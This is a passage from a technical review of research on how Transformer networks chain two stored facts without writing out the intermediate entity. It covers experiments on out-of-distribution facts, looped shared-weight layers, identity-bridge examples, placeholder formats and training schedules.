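The capacity measurements by Johnston and colleagues also suggest that the networks store each fact twice, which fitted the results far better than storing every answer separately or using one copy for both hops. When the networks wrote out the intermediate person (the bridge entity), the results came close to what one copy per fact would require. This evidence is indirect, since it assumes that a network can hold about 2 bits per parameter, and linear probes did not reveal the bridge entity in these networks.

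Pretrained language models show hints of the same problem. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) tested back-patching, which puts a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one. If the upper layers lack the second fact but the lower layers have it, this should give the model another chance to look it up. The paper reports that the correct answer often emerged, and Venuto and Venuto put the recovery rate at up to 66 per cent of the questions the models had previously got wrong.

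### Removing a fact from the second position

OOD facts appear in no training chains, as either first or second hops, so comparing them with ID facts doesn't isolate the effect of position. To isolate it, Ye and colleagues chose some ID facts and removed every training question that used them as the second hop. Those facts could still appear as first hops.

In the small graph, this would mean dropping the question about Sasha's mother's birth year, so that no training question used (Michelle, born in, 1964) as its second hop. The network should fail on Barack's wife's birth year but still be able to learn other questions about Barack's wife. In the experiment, the network did consistently fail on questions that needed a removed fact as their second hop, while its accuracy on other questions did not change.

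The first version of this test had no atomic facts in training, and the second used the full training set. In the second version, the network also learnt each removed fact on its own but still couldn't use it as a second hop, so poor general knowledge of the fact can't explain the failure. The result fits the explanation that the network has a copy of the fact in its lower layers but none in its upper layers.

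It also fits an explanation that doesn't mention layers. Chang and colleagues argue that networks generalise by substituting parts of questions that have led to the same results. Applied to the small graph, this reasoning gives different predictions for the two positions:

- **Malia's mother's birth year:** "Malia, mother" and "Sasha, mother" both lead to Michelle. Swapping one for the other gives a question about Sasha's mother's birth year, which is in the training set.
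- **Barack's wife's brother:** Swapping "Barack, wife" for "Sasha, mother" gives a question about Sasha's mother's brother. That question is not in the training set either, and neither is any other two-hop question that uses Michelle's brother as its second hop.

The training data alone could therefore be enough to predict which test questions an ordinary network fails. But substitution doesn't explain why changing the network's design can help when the data stay the same. Chang and colleagues suggest that a network might go beyond this limit by reusing one computation for both hops, but their task could not test this because it used a different table for each hop. The explanation based on layers gives a reason why a standard Transformer can't reuse a computation this way.

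### Why an isolated fact can still come first

Surprisingly, an OOD fact works as a first hop even though training never uses it in a chain. Ye and colleagues attribute this to one-way attention. Later tokens can't affect the model's state at "mother", so that state is the same in "Malia, mother" and "Malia, mother, born in". Training on the single fact therefore teaches the model to represent Michelle at "mother", which is where answering the two-hop question requires it.

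The state must also have a form the upper layers can use. As described earlier, states for Michelle from OOD facts gradually come to resemble those from ID facts if ID facts are common enough. The upper layers have already learnt to find Michelle's birth year from the ID-derived states, so they can then also find it from the state produced by "Malia, mother".

The second hop does not benefit in this way. The single fact "Michelle, brother" begins with Michelle's token, while "Barack, wife, brother" never contains it. The two inputs share no opening tokens, so training on one does not directly shape the states the other produces.

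Ye and colleagues call the success on Test-OI "illusory" because the network has not learnt to use isolated facts in chains generally. That seems too strong a description of how the network answers. Patching experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed that the upper layers can use an OOD-derived state for Michelle in place of an ID-derived one, so the network appears to answer through the bridge entity. However, training on single facts puts that state in a usable position only by accident.

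Johnston and colleagues did not find this success. They trained their networks on every fact as a single-hop question but left selected people, relations or facts out of one position in the two-hop questions. The networks failed on two-hop questions with a left-out item in either position, even when the only new element was a first-hop fact that had not appeared in that position during training.

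The wording of their questions may be the reason. Their single-hop questions had the form "What was Bob's boss?", and training scored only the answer that followed. The network could therefore retrieve the boss's name as late as the question mark, which is too late for a two-hop question about "Bob's boss's employer". In the symbolic task, the answer to a single fact comes straight after the relation, so the network has to retrieve it there. But the networks in the symbolic task were also much smaller, and no experiment has separated the effect of wording from that of size.

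### Mapping an answer or looking it up

It may still seem odd that a network can train on (Michelle, brother, Craig) for millions of steps without its upper layers learning the fact. All eight layers process it every time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing what the upper layers receive in the two kinds of input:

| Input | Layer-5 state at the last position | What layers 6 to 8 have to do |
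|---|---|---|
| Michelle, brother | Craig | Turn the state for Craig into the output "Craig" |
| Barack, wife, brother | brother | Fetch Michelle from the state at "wife" and look up her brother |

For the single fact, the lower layers finish the lookup by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to convert the result into the output format, which Zhang and colleagues call mapping. Training the upper layers to map Craig to "Craig" does not teach them that he is Michelle's brother.

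To test this, they tried to predict the network's final state from an earlier one using a single matrix, W:

final state ≈ W × state at layer ℓ.

Both states come from the last position. They fitted W on some of the inputs and tested it on others, measuring the squared error and cosine similarity between the predicted and actual states. For single facts, the fit from layer 5 was nearly perfect, so one fixed linear transformation could replace almost everything the upper layers did at that position. For two-hop questions, the fit from layer 5 was much worse, and it improved gradually over the remaining layers.

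The good fit is strong evidence for mapping. The poor fit is less informative than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They take it as a sign that the second hop needs non-linear operations, but according to Wang and colleagues, the layer-5 state at "born in" doesn't depend on the person in the question, so no calculation that uses this state alone, linear or otherwise, could produce the right birth year. The poor fit therefore shows that information still has to arrive from "wife", but not how complicated the later lookup is.

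Attention blocking gives more direct evidence. In the two-hop test described earlier, accuracy fell to nearly zero when Zhang and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the bridge state in layers 6 to 8. For single facts such as "Michelle, born in", blocking attention to Michelle in those layers had only a minor effect, while blocking it in the lower layers greatly reduced accuracy. The upper layers therefore depend on the bridge state when the model chains two facts, but hardly use the subject's position when it recalls a single fact.

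The upper layers must perform lookups to answer Test-II and Test-OI questions, so the claim that they map and don't look anything up is wrong if taken literally. They can perform lookups, but not for particular facts. Read this way, the claim agrees with Wang and colleagues' account and adds a reason why training on single facts doesn't enable the upper layers to look those facts up.

Zhang and colleagues then trained layers 6 to 8 directly on the missing lookups. After 3.5 million steps of ordinary training, they collected layer-5 states for entities and relations from the two-hop training questions. For each OOD fact, they fed the matching pair of states into layer 6 and trained the upper layers to produce the correct tail entity. For Michelle's brother, the inputs would be a bridge state for Michelle and a state for "brother", and the target would be Craig. They alternated this with ordinary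 training so the network would keep its existing abilities.

The extra training took 7,750 steps and less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original run. Accuracy rose substantially on both Test-IO and Test-OO, although no two-hop training question contained an OOD fact. Some improvement was likely, because the procedure trains the network on almost exactly the step it was diagnosed as lacking. But training the upper layers on these facts should not have been enough if the network had another serious fault, such as a badly formed bridge state.

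### Position alone is not enough

Another possibility is that OOD facts fail because the network has never seen them in the right position in the input. In "Michelle, brother", the relation is the second token, but in a two-hop question the second relation is the third token. Venuto and Venuto tested this in a standard Transformer by adding copies of single facts with a meaningless placeholder in front, such as "placeholder, Michelle, brother". This puts "Michelle" in the first relation's position and "brother" in the second's.

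Adding only the OOD facts in this form did not help the network chain two OOD facts. It succeeded only when the ID facts also appeared with the placeholder. Both results come from a small graph with 200 entities. Adding only the OOD facts also failed on the full-sized graph.

A possible explanation is that the lower layers can still look up "placeholder, Michelle, brother" because the input names Michelle, so nothing forces the network to store the fact in its upper layers. Venuto and Venuto suggest that ID facts connect the new format to the two-hop questions. The network would learn to process, say, Michelle's birth year the same way in both, and then extend this to OOD facts in the placeholder format. Their evidence is accuracy scores, which don't show whether a second copy formed in the upper layers.

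Their result limits a conclusion by Ye and colleagues, who wrote that a network can use a fact as the second hop only after that fact has appeared as the second hop of a training question. This is true of the usual training data, but with other data a network can learn to use a fact as a second hop even if the fact never appears in a two-hop training question.

The form in which the bridge entity reaches the second lookup also matters. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a separate study from that of Zhang and colleagues, used two unconnected graphs of 500 entities each. Its networks trained on the single facts of both graphs but on two-hop questions from only the first. An ordinary eight-layer Transformer correctly answered at most 1.2 per cent of the two-hop questions about the second graph. This failure is weak evidence by itself, because the network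 also got fewer than a third of the unseen questions about the first graph right. The first graph had only two training questions per single fact, far below the ratios at which other experiments succeeded.

Their modified networks run the same four layers twice, so both hops can use the same stored facts. Between the two passes, the network turns its prediction of the bridge entity into that entity's input vector, the vector it would have received if the question had named the entity. With this step, one version answered almost all questions about the second graph. Zhang and Chen then passed on the hidden state instead, rescaled to the usual length of an input vector. The network still identified the right bridge entity for at least 99.9 per cent of the questions, but its accuracy never rose above about 3 per cent. At least at this low ratio, giving the second hop access to the stored fact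 is not enough if the entity arrives in an unfamiliar form.

Zhang and Chen also found that a network can lose the second hop after learning it. Most controlled experiments train the network to predict only the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. When they trained the same version on every token, its accuracy on the second graph reached 78 per cent on average but ended at 49 per cent. The network could still state all the single facts and usually still identified the bridge entity. Inserting the correct bridge entity by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. They traced the drop to the second hop but do not know the cause.

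### Comparing two entities

Comparison also requires two facts, but an ordinary Transformer can do it even when both are OOD. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 entities that had 20 attributes each. They randomly assigned one of 20 ordered values to each attribute of each entity, and 10 per cent of these facts were OOD.

Each attribute has three labels. For birth years, they could be "earlier", "same year" and "later". For an attribute a and two entities e₁ and e₂ with values v₁ and v₂, the rule is:

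- if v₁ < v₂, the answer is "earlier";
- if v₁ = v₂, the answer is "same year";
- if v₁ > v₂, the answer is "later".

The input lists the attribute and then the two entities. Given "born in, Barack, Michelle", the network should answer "earlier", because Barack was born in 1961 and Michelle in 1964. Training included all the single facts and some of the comparisons between entities whose values were ID facts. With φ = 7.2, the network again learnt its training data first and generalised much later. This time it also learnt to compare entities whose values it had seen only in isolation.

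Using activation patching and the logit lens, Wang and colleagues found a different circuit from the one for chaining:

| Layer | At "born in" | At "Barack" | At "Michelle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (output) | | | earlier |
| 7 | earlier, same year, later | | |
| 5 | | 1961 | 1964 |
| 0 (input) | born in | Barack | Michelle |

The lower layers retrieve both birth years, each at its own entity's position. The upper layers then compare the years and select one of the labels already represented at the "born in" position. After grokking, changing the first entity no longer affected the layer-5 state at the second entity's position, so neither lookup depends on the other.

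This parallel arrangement explains why comparison works on OOD facts. Both lookups take place in the lower layers, where the network stores every fact it has learnt, including those that never appeared in a comparison. The upper layers only have to compare the values, which they can learn to do from ID facts. Even if Craig's birth year appears in training only as an isolated fact, the network can retrieve 1962 and compare it with 1964 like any other pair of years.

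The circuit developed gradually. The three labels were readable at the attribute's position throughout grokking, but the two values became readable at the entities' positions only as grokking progressed. In the chaining task, the bridge entity was readable from the start. Word order probably explains the difference. A single fact has the form "Barack, born in", while a comparison starts "born in, Barack", so the two inputs produce different states. The network has to learn to retrieve the value when the attribute comes first. Both orders rely on the lower layers, so this doesn't require a copy of the fact in higher layers.

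Comparison is also easier for reasons unrelated to circuits, because the network chooses between three labels instead of 2,000 entities, and approximate values are often enough to rank a pair. With 20 equally likely values, always answering "earlier" would be right for 47.5 per cent of random pairs. This difference in difficulty can't account for a chaining accuracy of zero in networks that have learned both facts.

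A question that mixes the two tasks, such as whether Barack's wife was born before Craig, could test this explanation. The network could look up Craig's birth year immediately, but it would have to identify Michelle before looking up hers. If the explanation is right, the network should fail when Michelle's birth year is an OOD fact and succeed when only Craig's is.

### Comparisons that require a search

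Wang and colleagues made the comparison task harder by removing the OOD facts from training altogether. The network could learn about the missing values only from comparisons with entities whose values it knew. Suppose training omits the ages of Ann and Bea but includes these facts:

1. Ann is younger than Carl.
2. Carl is 30 and Dora is 40.
3. Dora is younger than Bea.

It follows that Ann is younger than Bea, but only through both Carl and Dora. Every test question required two such connecting entities, and the full set of facts contained few clues about which to use. The training data contained 18,000 single facts, 437,000 comparisons between entities with known values and 108,000 comparisons between a known and an unknown value.

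For contrast, they gave the facts about one attribute at a time to two language models of 2024, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as sentences in the prompt. The prompt contained either all the facts, about 28,200 on average, or a selection of about 5,400 that was enough to find the answer. GPT-4-Turbo could take only the selection because of its limited context length. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where random guessing would score 33.3:

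| Model | Facts in the prompt | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Selection | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | All | 28.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Selection | 37.3 | 12.0 |
| Transformer trained on the facts | None | 99.3 | Not applicable |

All of these percentages are consistent with a test of 150 questions. If the test was that size, the highest language model score, 37.3 per cent, is only about one standard error above chance.

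Gemini scored very low with written reasoning because it often concluded that the answer could not be determined. It did so in 70.7 per cent of its responses when all the facts were in the prompt, and Wang and colleagues counted these responses as wrong. About 39 per cent of the other responses were correct, which is close to chance. Most of the reasoning that led to a correct answer contained invented facts or logical errors.

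Wang and colleagues found that during training the Transformer had inferred most of the missing values, which the training data never stated. It therefore did not have to do this search when it received a question. It used the same parallel circuit as before to look up two values and compare them.

The training data contained enough information for this. Each unknown value appeared in about 54 comparisons with known ones. Any two entities have a 1 in 20 chance of sharing a value, so the probability that at least one of the 54 comparisons gives an exact match is

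1 − 0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 0.94.

For example, if training includes the fact that Ann is the same age as someone who is 28, she must be 28. Even without an exact match, her other comparisons narrow down her age. The network could therefore infer each missing value separately over its many passes through the data.

This makes the contrast with the language models an unfair test of memory. The small Transformer trained on 545,000 comparisons with their answers, in the same format as the test questions. The language models received the facts once, in random order, with no training on the task. The gap of more than 60 percentage points therefore reflects both storing facts in the weights and practising the task. Fine-tuning a large model on the same facts, or putting the inferred values in its prompt, would help separate these effects. The experiment does show that training can turn scattered comparisons into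 stored values that a network can use immediately.

The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro is now mainly of historical interest. A follow-up, *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025), tested the later models o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on a different task. The models had to find an unknown number, three steps away from any known number, by working through a network of additions. Problems contained about 400 to 6,500 facts on average, depending on their difficulty. The models had all the facts in the prompt and could reason at length before answering.

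A specially designed network that stored the facts in its weights scored higher than both, and its lead grew as the problem got larger. But standard Transformers consistently failed. To continue a chain of additions, a network has to work out a number and then treat it as the value of a named quantity in the next sum. Wang and Sun suspect that ordinary Transformers do this badly because they represent the same thing one way in the upper layers, where it is an answer, and another way in the lower layers, where it is the subject of a fact. Their design counteracts this, but it requires researchers to know in advance where in the network those representations form.

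## Shared layers and identity examples as repairs for the second step

An ordinary Transformer can't name Barack's wife's brother because its upper layers have no copy of (Michelle, brother, Craig). If the upper layers had the same weights as the lower ones, they would have that fact as soon as the lower layers learnt it. Suppose a network runs the same four layers twice. It would find Michelle at the word "wife" on the first run, then look up her brother on the second with the weights it already uses to complete "Michelle, brother".

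Sharing layers also reduces the number of items a network stores to chain A ID facts, from up to 2A to A. This matters most for OOD facts, because weight decay makes an ordinary network less likely to store a second copy of them, whereas a network with shared layers needs only one.

This only works if the network can retrieve the stored fact. The shared layers learn to look up Michelle's brother from her input vector, but on the second run they receive a hidden state instead. In Zhang and Chen's looped networks, which were trained at a low ratio, the second hop failed on such a state. Training therefore has to make the hidden state similar enough to the input vector that the same lookup works on both.

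Boshi Wang and colleagues ran the first test in 2024. They gave the last four layers of their network the same weights as the first four, much as the earlier Universal Transformer reuses its layers. The network began to answer Test-OO questions correctly, but its accuracy on them rose much more slowly than on Test-II.

### Results on all four splits

Zhang and colleagues used the same arrangement and measured accuracy on every split. The table gives their results in per cent for symbolic data, with a second network built on the newer Llama design:

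| Looped network | Test-II | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama style | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |

Their ordinary network stayed near zero on Test-IO and Test-OO, so sharing weights makes a large difference in both designs. The size of the gain is uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper reports lower figures for the shared network, 80 per cent on Test-OI and 60 per cent on Test-OO, without explaining the difference. Depth may be the reason. Among looped networks with 4, 8, 16 and 24 layers, the deeper ones generalised better and faster, while the smallest was unstable and reached only about 10 per cent on Test-OO.

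They also used cosine similarity to check whether the looped network's second run receives Michelle in a form similar to the one its first run receives. Layer 5 has the same weights as layer 1, so they compared the states after layer 5 in a two-hop question with those after layer 1 in the matching single fact. They also compared the states after layer 4, where the second run begins, with the input vectors.

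| States compared | Ordinary | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge after layer 4, and the bridge entity's input vector | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Second relation after layer 4, and its input vector | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Bridge after layer 5, and the same entity after layer 1 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Second relation after layer 5, and the same relation after layer 1 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

The looped network scores higher on three of the four measures. On the fourth, the state for "brother" resembles its input vector less than in the ordinary network, but one layer later it closely matches the state from the single fact. The network evidently doesn't need to recreate the input vector exactly. The same pattern appeared for questions whose second hop was an OOD fact, which is more important because it shows that the alignment extends to facts that training never used in that position.

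### Teaching the upper layers without sharing

If sharing works because both halves of the network can look up the same facts, training each half on those facts should have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues tried this in two ways:

1. They trained an ordinary network as usual, but after each pass through the data they also fed the input vectors of every single fact directly into layer 5 and trained the upper half to give the answer.
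2. They removed the single facts from ordinary training and taught them to the lower and upper halves separately, while the whole network trained only on two-hop questions.

| Training | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Over 80 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Upper half also taught the single facts | About 6 | Nearly 100 | About 4 |
| Both halves taught separately | 25 | High | 15 |

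With the first method, the network could use almost any OOD fact as the second hop, which is strong evidence that the missing lookup caused the failure on Test-IO. But it lost most of its ability to use an OOD fact as the first hop. For example, it could now name Barack's wife's brother, but usually not Malia's mother's birth year. Accuracy on Test-OO stayed low because it requires both abilities.

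Zhang and colleagues suspect that teaching the same facts in two forms stopped the states for Michelle from converging. The second method avoids this duplication and, as they expected, did better on both splits, but it remained far behind the shared network. Sharing layers therefore does more than provide access to the fact; it also seems to keep the two halves' representations compatible.

The retraining of layers 6 to 8 described earlier avoids this conflict differently, by training the upper layers on the trained network's own hidden states instead of on input vectors. Zhang and colleagues list the extra training stage and computation as drawbacks. A bigger obstacle is that the method requires knowing which layer holds the bridge entity and collecting a suitable hidden state for every entity and relation, which would be much harder in a language model trained on ordinary text.

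### Running the same layers more often

Kohli and colleagues studied what happens when a network runs its shared layers more than twice. Their design has a block of L layers that it applies R times. If h⁽⁰⁾ is the input and f is the whole block, then

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾), for r = 0, …, R − 1,

and the answer comes from h⁽ᴿ⁾. The effective depth is L × R, but the network stores only L layers of weights.

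The experiments used four-layer blocks with R set to 1, 2, 4 or 8 and the usual graph of 2,000 entities. With R = 1, the network is an ordinary four-layer Transformer, and it failed completely on Test-OO. With R = 2, accuracy rose well above zero and levelled off after about 7,000 passes through the data. With R = 4, accuracy levelled off after about 2,000 passes, or 1.2 million steps, which took less time overall even though each step took more computation.

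Extra depth doesn't explain the improvement. An ordinary eight-layer network does the same amount of computation as the looped network with R = 2 but never answered a Test-OO question correctly. In the looped network, logit-lens readings showed the bridge entity first and then the right answer.

Kohli and colleagues diagnose the ordinary network slightly differently from Wang and colleagues, who could read the bridge entity in an OOD question at layer 5. In Kohli and colleagues' network, it became readable only from layer 7, which they suggest is too late for the second hop. This delay could contribute to failure on Test-OO, but it can't be the whole problem, because ordinary networks also fail on Test-IO, where an ID fact supplies the bridge.

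### Chains longer than those in training

A network that has learnt one reusable lookup should be able to follow a longer chain by repeating it. Kohli and colleagues tested this on a graph of 200 entities and 10 relations. They trained on two-hop questions until accuracy on unseen ones reached 95 per cent, then added three-hop questions, and so on.

With six loops, the network learnt chains of up to 13 hops, and with eight loops, up to 16. That is about two layers per hop. The networks could answer longer questions only when given more loops at test time than in training, which took the six-loop network to 17 hops and the eight-loop network to 24. Networks trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from extra loops, and ordinary networks with 8, 16 or 24 layers never went beyond the chain lengths they had learnt.

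Varying the number of loops during training also helped. Kohli and colleagues chose a number between two and eight at random for each batch. The network needed more than 1.3 million training steps to reach four-hop questions, but each extra hop then took fewer than 8,000. It exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on chains of up to 22 hops. These results are what one would expect if the network had learned an operation it could repeat.

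Part of the advantage came from the training data, since networks that learned faster moved on to longer chains. When every network trained on chains of up to 12 hops, the six-loop network reached 14 hops at test time, while the eight-loop and variable-loop networks both reached 19. The variable schedule therefore extends the range mainly by helping the network learn longer chains during training.

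The method has several weaknesses:

- **Too many loops:** The lead of the correct answer over its nearest rival grows at first, reaches a peak and then shrinks. Kohli and colleagues call this overthinking. The peak is lower for longer chains, so those answers are the first to go wrong. Feeding the original input back in at every loop, a remedy from earlier work, did not solve the problem.
- **Knowing when to stop:** A simple rule is to stop when the output hardly changes from one loop to the next, but this often stopped the network while it was still uncertain. Stopping only when the output was both stable and confident worked better.
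- **Sensitivity to starting weights:** The main experiments set some weights to zero so that each block initially passed its input through unchanged. With standard random starting weights, five runs of the same five-loop network gave very different results. One showed no benefit from extra loops, while three benefited to varying degrees but also got worse when they ran for too long.

An earlier version of the experiment seemed to show much better results. Networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops also did well on 80-hop questions. But activation patching on a 60-hop question showed that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations, and hardly at all on where the chain began.

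A graph with random tails makes this shortcut possible because different paths merge. If 200 people each have one randomly chosen boss, only about 126 people are bosses. After ten such relations in a row, only about 32 endpoints are possible, whoever the chain starts from. Kohli and colleagues fixed this by making every relation a permutation, so that no two people share a boss and the endpoint always depends on the starting person. The results of 17 to 24 hops come from this corrected graph.

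### Examples that map an entity to itself

Changing the training data might avoid the need for a new architecture. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) added examples whose input and answer are the same bridge entity, such as "Michelle" followed by "Michelle". They call this an identity bridge. They argue that single facts never require a network to connect Michelle as an answer with Michelle as a subject.

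The test for the connection was to copy the state at "wife" from "Barack, wife" and use it in place of "Michelle" in "Michelle, born in". Without identity examples, the network completely failed to answer out-of-distribution questions correctly.

Their task is simpler than the random graph because heads, bridges and answers belong to three separate sets and there is only one second-hop relation. The number of first-hop relations, C, measures the task's complexity. Unlike the other experiments, the main version has no two-hop questions in training, so the network has to answer them after training only on single facts and identity examples.

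At C = 1, accuracy on two-hop questions was close to 100 per cent, but it fell steadily as C rose to 9, both for GPT-2 and networks modelled on Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. Smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay recovered much of the lost accuracy. When Lin and colleagues kept only some of the identity examples, accuracy roughly matched the share they kept, which suggests that each bridge entity needs its own example.

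### How identity examples create a shortcut

Lin and colleagues explain the result with a much simpler model. Every input token has a fixed list of scores, one for each possible output. The model adds up the lists for all the tokens in the question and chooses the output with the highest total. Together, the lists form a table, and gradient descent tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) that still gives each training answer a lead of at least 1. This norm is smaller when lists share the same pattern.

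For C = 1 and a large number of entities, solving their equations gives approximately these scores:

| Input token | Michelle | Other people | 1964 | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Michelle | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wife | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| born in | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

For "Barack, wife, born in", the total is 1.25 for 1964, 0.75 for other years and 0.25 for Michelle, so the model answers 1964. Training never linked Barack to that year, but he gets a score for it because that makes his list exactly half of Michelle's, and proportional lists add less to the norm. Each such pair adds 2.5, compared with about 2.83 if Barack's score for 1964 were zero.

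The identity example makes Michelle's list suitable for sharing, because the list then has to support both Michelle herself and her birth year. Lin and colleagues prove that the model answers every two-hop question correctly with identity examples and none correctly without them. Without them, Barack's list still favours Michelle, but the two relations together favour people and years equally, so the model ranks Michelle, the bridge entity, above her birth year.

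But this solution is a shortcut, as Lin and colleagues themselves describe it, not a two-step inference. If the question is just "Barack, born in", 1964 again scores highest, although Barack was born in 1961. Training doesn't correct this, because the heads in this task have no second-hop facts of their own.

The shortcut also explains why accuracy falls as C rises. If the graph includes mothers as well as wives, Barack's list has to support the birth years of both women. Adding the scores for "mother" doesn't show which year belongs to his mother. In networks with stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights, the states for "Barack, wife" and "Michelle" were more alike, which may let the network use the bridge entity more directly. Identity examples were not enough for three-hop questions even in the simple model, which also needed training on two-hop questions.

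In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) reach a related result for a simplified model with one attention layer. They treat two-hop inference as a kind of analogy. If the model learns that two animals have feathers, it gives them similar internal features, and when it then learns that one is a bird, it predicts that the other is too. Similarly, an identity example gives "Barack, wife" and "Michelle" a common answer. Their features become similar, so what the model learns about Michelle carries over to Barack.

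Xu and colleagues prove that identity examples are necessary for two-hop inference in this model. This can't be true of Transformers in general, because without identity examples, ordinary networks answer Test-II questions and looped networks answer Test-OO questions. Those networks train on two-hop questions, which also push them to treat Michelle the same way whether she is the answer or the subject.

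Venuto and Venuto tried identity examples on a graph with 200 entities and 20 relations that could appear at either hop. They adapted the method and left out all two-hop training questions. Accuracy stayed at zero for both ID and OOD facts. This result fits the decline Lin and colleagues found as tasks became more complex, but it doesn't show whether identity examples would help a network that also trains on two-hop questions.

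### Repeating facts in the second position

Venuto and Venuto had more success with the placeholder format described earlier. When every ID and OOD fact also appeared in this format, an ordinary eight-layer Transformer eventually answered all the Test-OO questions on the small graph.

Sharing weights, as the looped networks do, is therefore only one way to make OOD facts usable in the second hop, so the failure isn't a fixed limit of the standard architecture. The network still needed to train on two-hop questions about ID facts. Without them, it failed on both ID and OOD chains, even when it trained on every fact in both formats.

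On the full-sized graph, the method adds 40,000 examples to about 313,600, an increase of 13 per cent, and needs no new information. But accuracy on that graph rose more slowly and had not reached 100 per cent when the run ended. Venuto and Venuto expect that longer training would close the gap, but they lacked the resources to test this.

The method also depends on how many OOD facts appear with the placeholder. When only some did, accuracy on the small graph rose only partway, and on the full-sized graph the network didn't generalise to OOD facts at all. This makes the method hard to apply to ordinary prose, where the second fact in a question has no fixed position and nobody has a complete list of the facts to repeat. Venuto and Venuto acknowledge that the format may not transfer directly.

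### Writing down the bridge entity

Training a network to write the bridge entity before the answer works better than any of these methods on Test-OO. Xinhao Yao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Explicit CoT Training*, using the data setup that Boshi Wang and colleagues introduced. According to Zhang and colleagues, Yao's network reached nearly 100 per cent on Test-OO, compared with 84 per cent for the looped GPT-2.

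Once the network has written "Michelle", the next forward pass can look up her brother in the lower layers, so the network needs neither a second copy of the fact nor a hidden state that resembles an input vector.

However, the training data must state the bridge entity for each two-hop example. On a synthetic graph this takes no extra work, because the program that generates the questions already has the bridge entity. For real text, someone has to identify and add the missing step. The network also has to produce more tokens for every answer, and it no longer reasons implicitly.

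Some looped designs fall between the two approaches. Zhang and Chen's network, which passes the bridge entity's input vector to the second run, gets much of the benefit of writing the entity's name without producing text. *DiscoLoop*, by Fu and colleagues (2026), also combines entity vectors with hidden states in its loop. Venuto and Venuto describe it as a response to a remaining problem with how looped Transformers represent the intermediate result.

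## Whether the long wait is needed

Sharing layers lets a network chain two OOD facts, but only after very long training. He et al. asked what the long training achieves, and whether better training data could achieve it sooner. They compared networks that had reached high accuracy in different ways, then gave them new facts to learn.

They used the usual graph, with 2,000 OOD facts, and a shared-weight design based on a small recursive network that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025. They set φ to 18 so that the generalising circuit would form quickly. An ordinary network at that ratio shows almost no delay on Test-II, so the wait in these experiments is mainly the wait for Test-OO, which limits how widely their conclusions apply.

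### The natural course

During training, He and colleagues tracked how often the network answered Test-OO questions correctly and how often the logit lens showed the right bridge entity in the network's middle layers.

The network fitted its training data at about 100,000 steps, began to find the bridge entity consistently by about 300,000 and gave stable answers only after a million. Most of the wait was therefore spent learning to use the bridge entity. For example, when asked for Malia's mother's brother, such a network could find Michelle by step 300,000 but might need another 700,000 steps to get reliably from her to Craig.

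Kohli and colleagues found a similar order in looped networks at φ = 7.2. Accuracy on Test-OO rose only after accuracy on Test-II was nearly perfect. That took between 20 and 100 times as many passes as fitting the training data, depending on which of their figures one uses.

### Putting the OOD facts into chains

He and colleagues then trained a network on extra two-hop questions that used the OOD facts. They looked up which OOD facts the Test-OO questions needed and paired each one with an ID fact. For Malia's mother's brother, the additions could be:

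- **OOD fact first:** Malia's mother's birth year (1964)
- **OOD fact second:** Sasha's mother's brother (Craig)

The test question itself stayed out of training, as did every other chain of two OOD facts.

With these additions, the bridge entity was readable for every correct test answer within 300,000 steps. He and colleagues conclude that this network reasons in the same way as the one that took a million steps. They recommend long training only when chains are scarce in the data. When there are enough chains, they write, training can stop once the network has fitted its training set.

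That last claim goes a little further than their result. The natural run fitted its training data at 100,000 steps, while the figure they give for the faster network is 300,000. The natural network could also find the bridge entity by about 300,000 steps, so the extra questions may not have made it appear any sooner. The extra questions clearly removed the long stretch in which the network could find the bridge entity but not reliably use it.

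It is also unclear how much data this took. Pairing each OOD fact with one partner in each position would add at most 4,000 questions to the 684,000 already in training, or less than 1 per cent. But He and colleagues say that the additions effectively gave OOD and ID facts equal supervision. At this ratio, an ID fact appears in about 18 training questions in each position, so giving OOD facts the same number would take up to 72,000 questions, or about 10 per cent.

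### A pathway that already exists

He and colleagues argue that the network forms the two-step pathway early, using ID facts, and gradually extends it to OOD facts during the long phase. The extra questions speed this up because they give the network the same practice with OOD facts as with ID facts.

Other experiments support part of this. In the ordinary networks that Ye and colleagues trained, the hidden states produced by OOD facts slowly joined clusters that ID facts had already formed. This would be expected if the OOD facts were being absorbed into an existing pathway, but it happened only for the first hop.

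The claim that the pathway exists early on is harder to extend to lower ratios. At φ = 9, the bridge state in the network of Wang and colleagues gained most of its influence on the answer only during grokking. At φ = 7.2, the looped networks of Kohli and colleagues could answer their training questions before the bridge entity was reliably readable, which happened only in the next stage. At these ratios, the network seems to build the pathway after memorising the training data.

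The network therefore goes through two waits, one before it can chain ID facts and another before it can extend this to OOD facts. The account by He and colleagues fits the second wait. Their experiments provide little evidence about the first, because a ratio of 18 nearly removes it.

Research outside factual inference also suggests that a network can learn the same things without a delay. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared grokked models with steadily trained ones on two tasks. They found that both learnt the same features, though they could differ greatly in how efficiently they encoded them. In one regime, steady training gave the more efficient encoding, and the researchers could compress the model five times as much as a grokked one.

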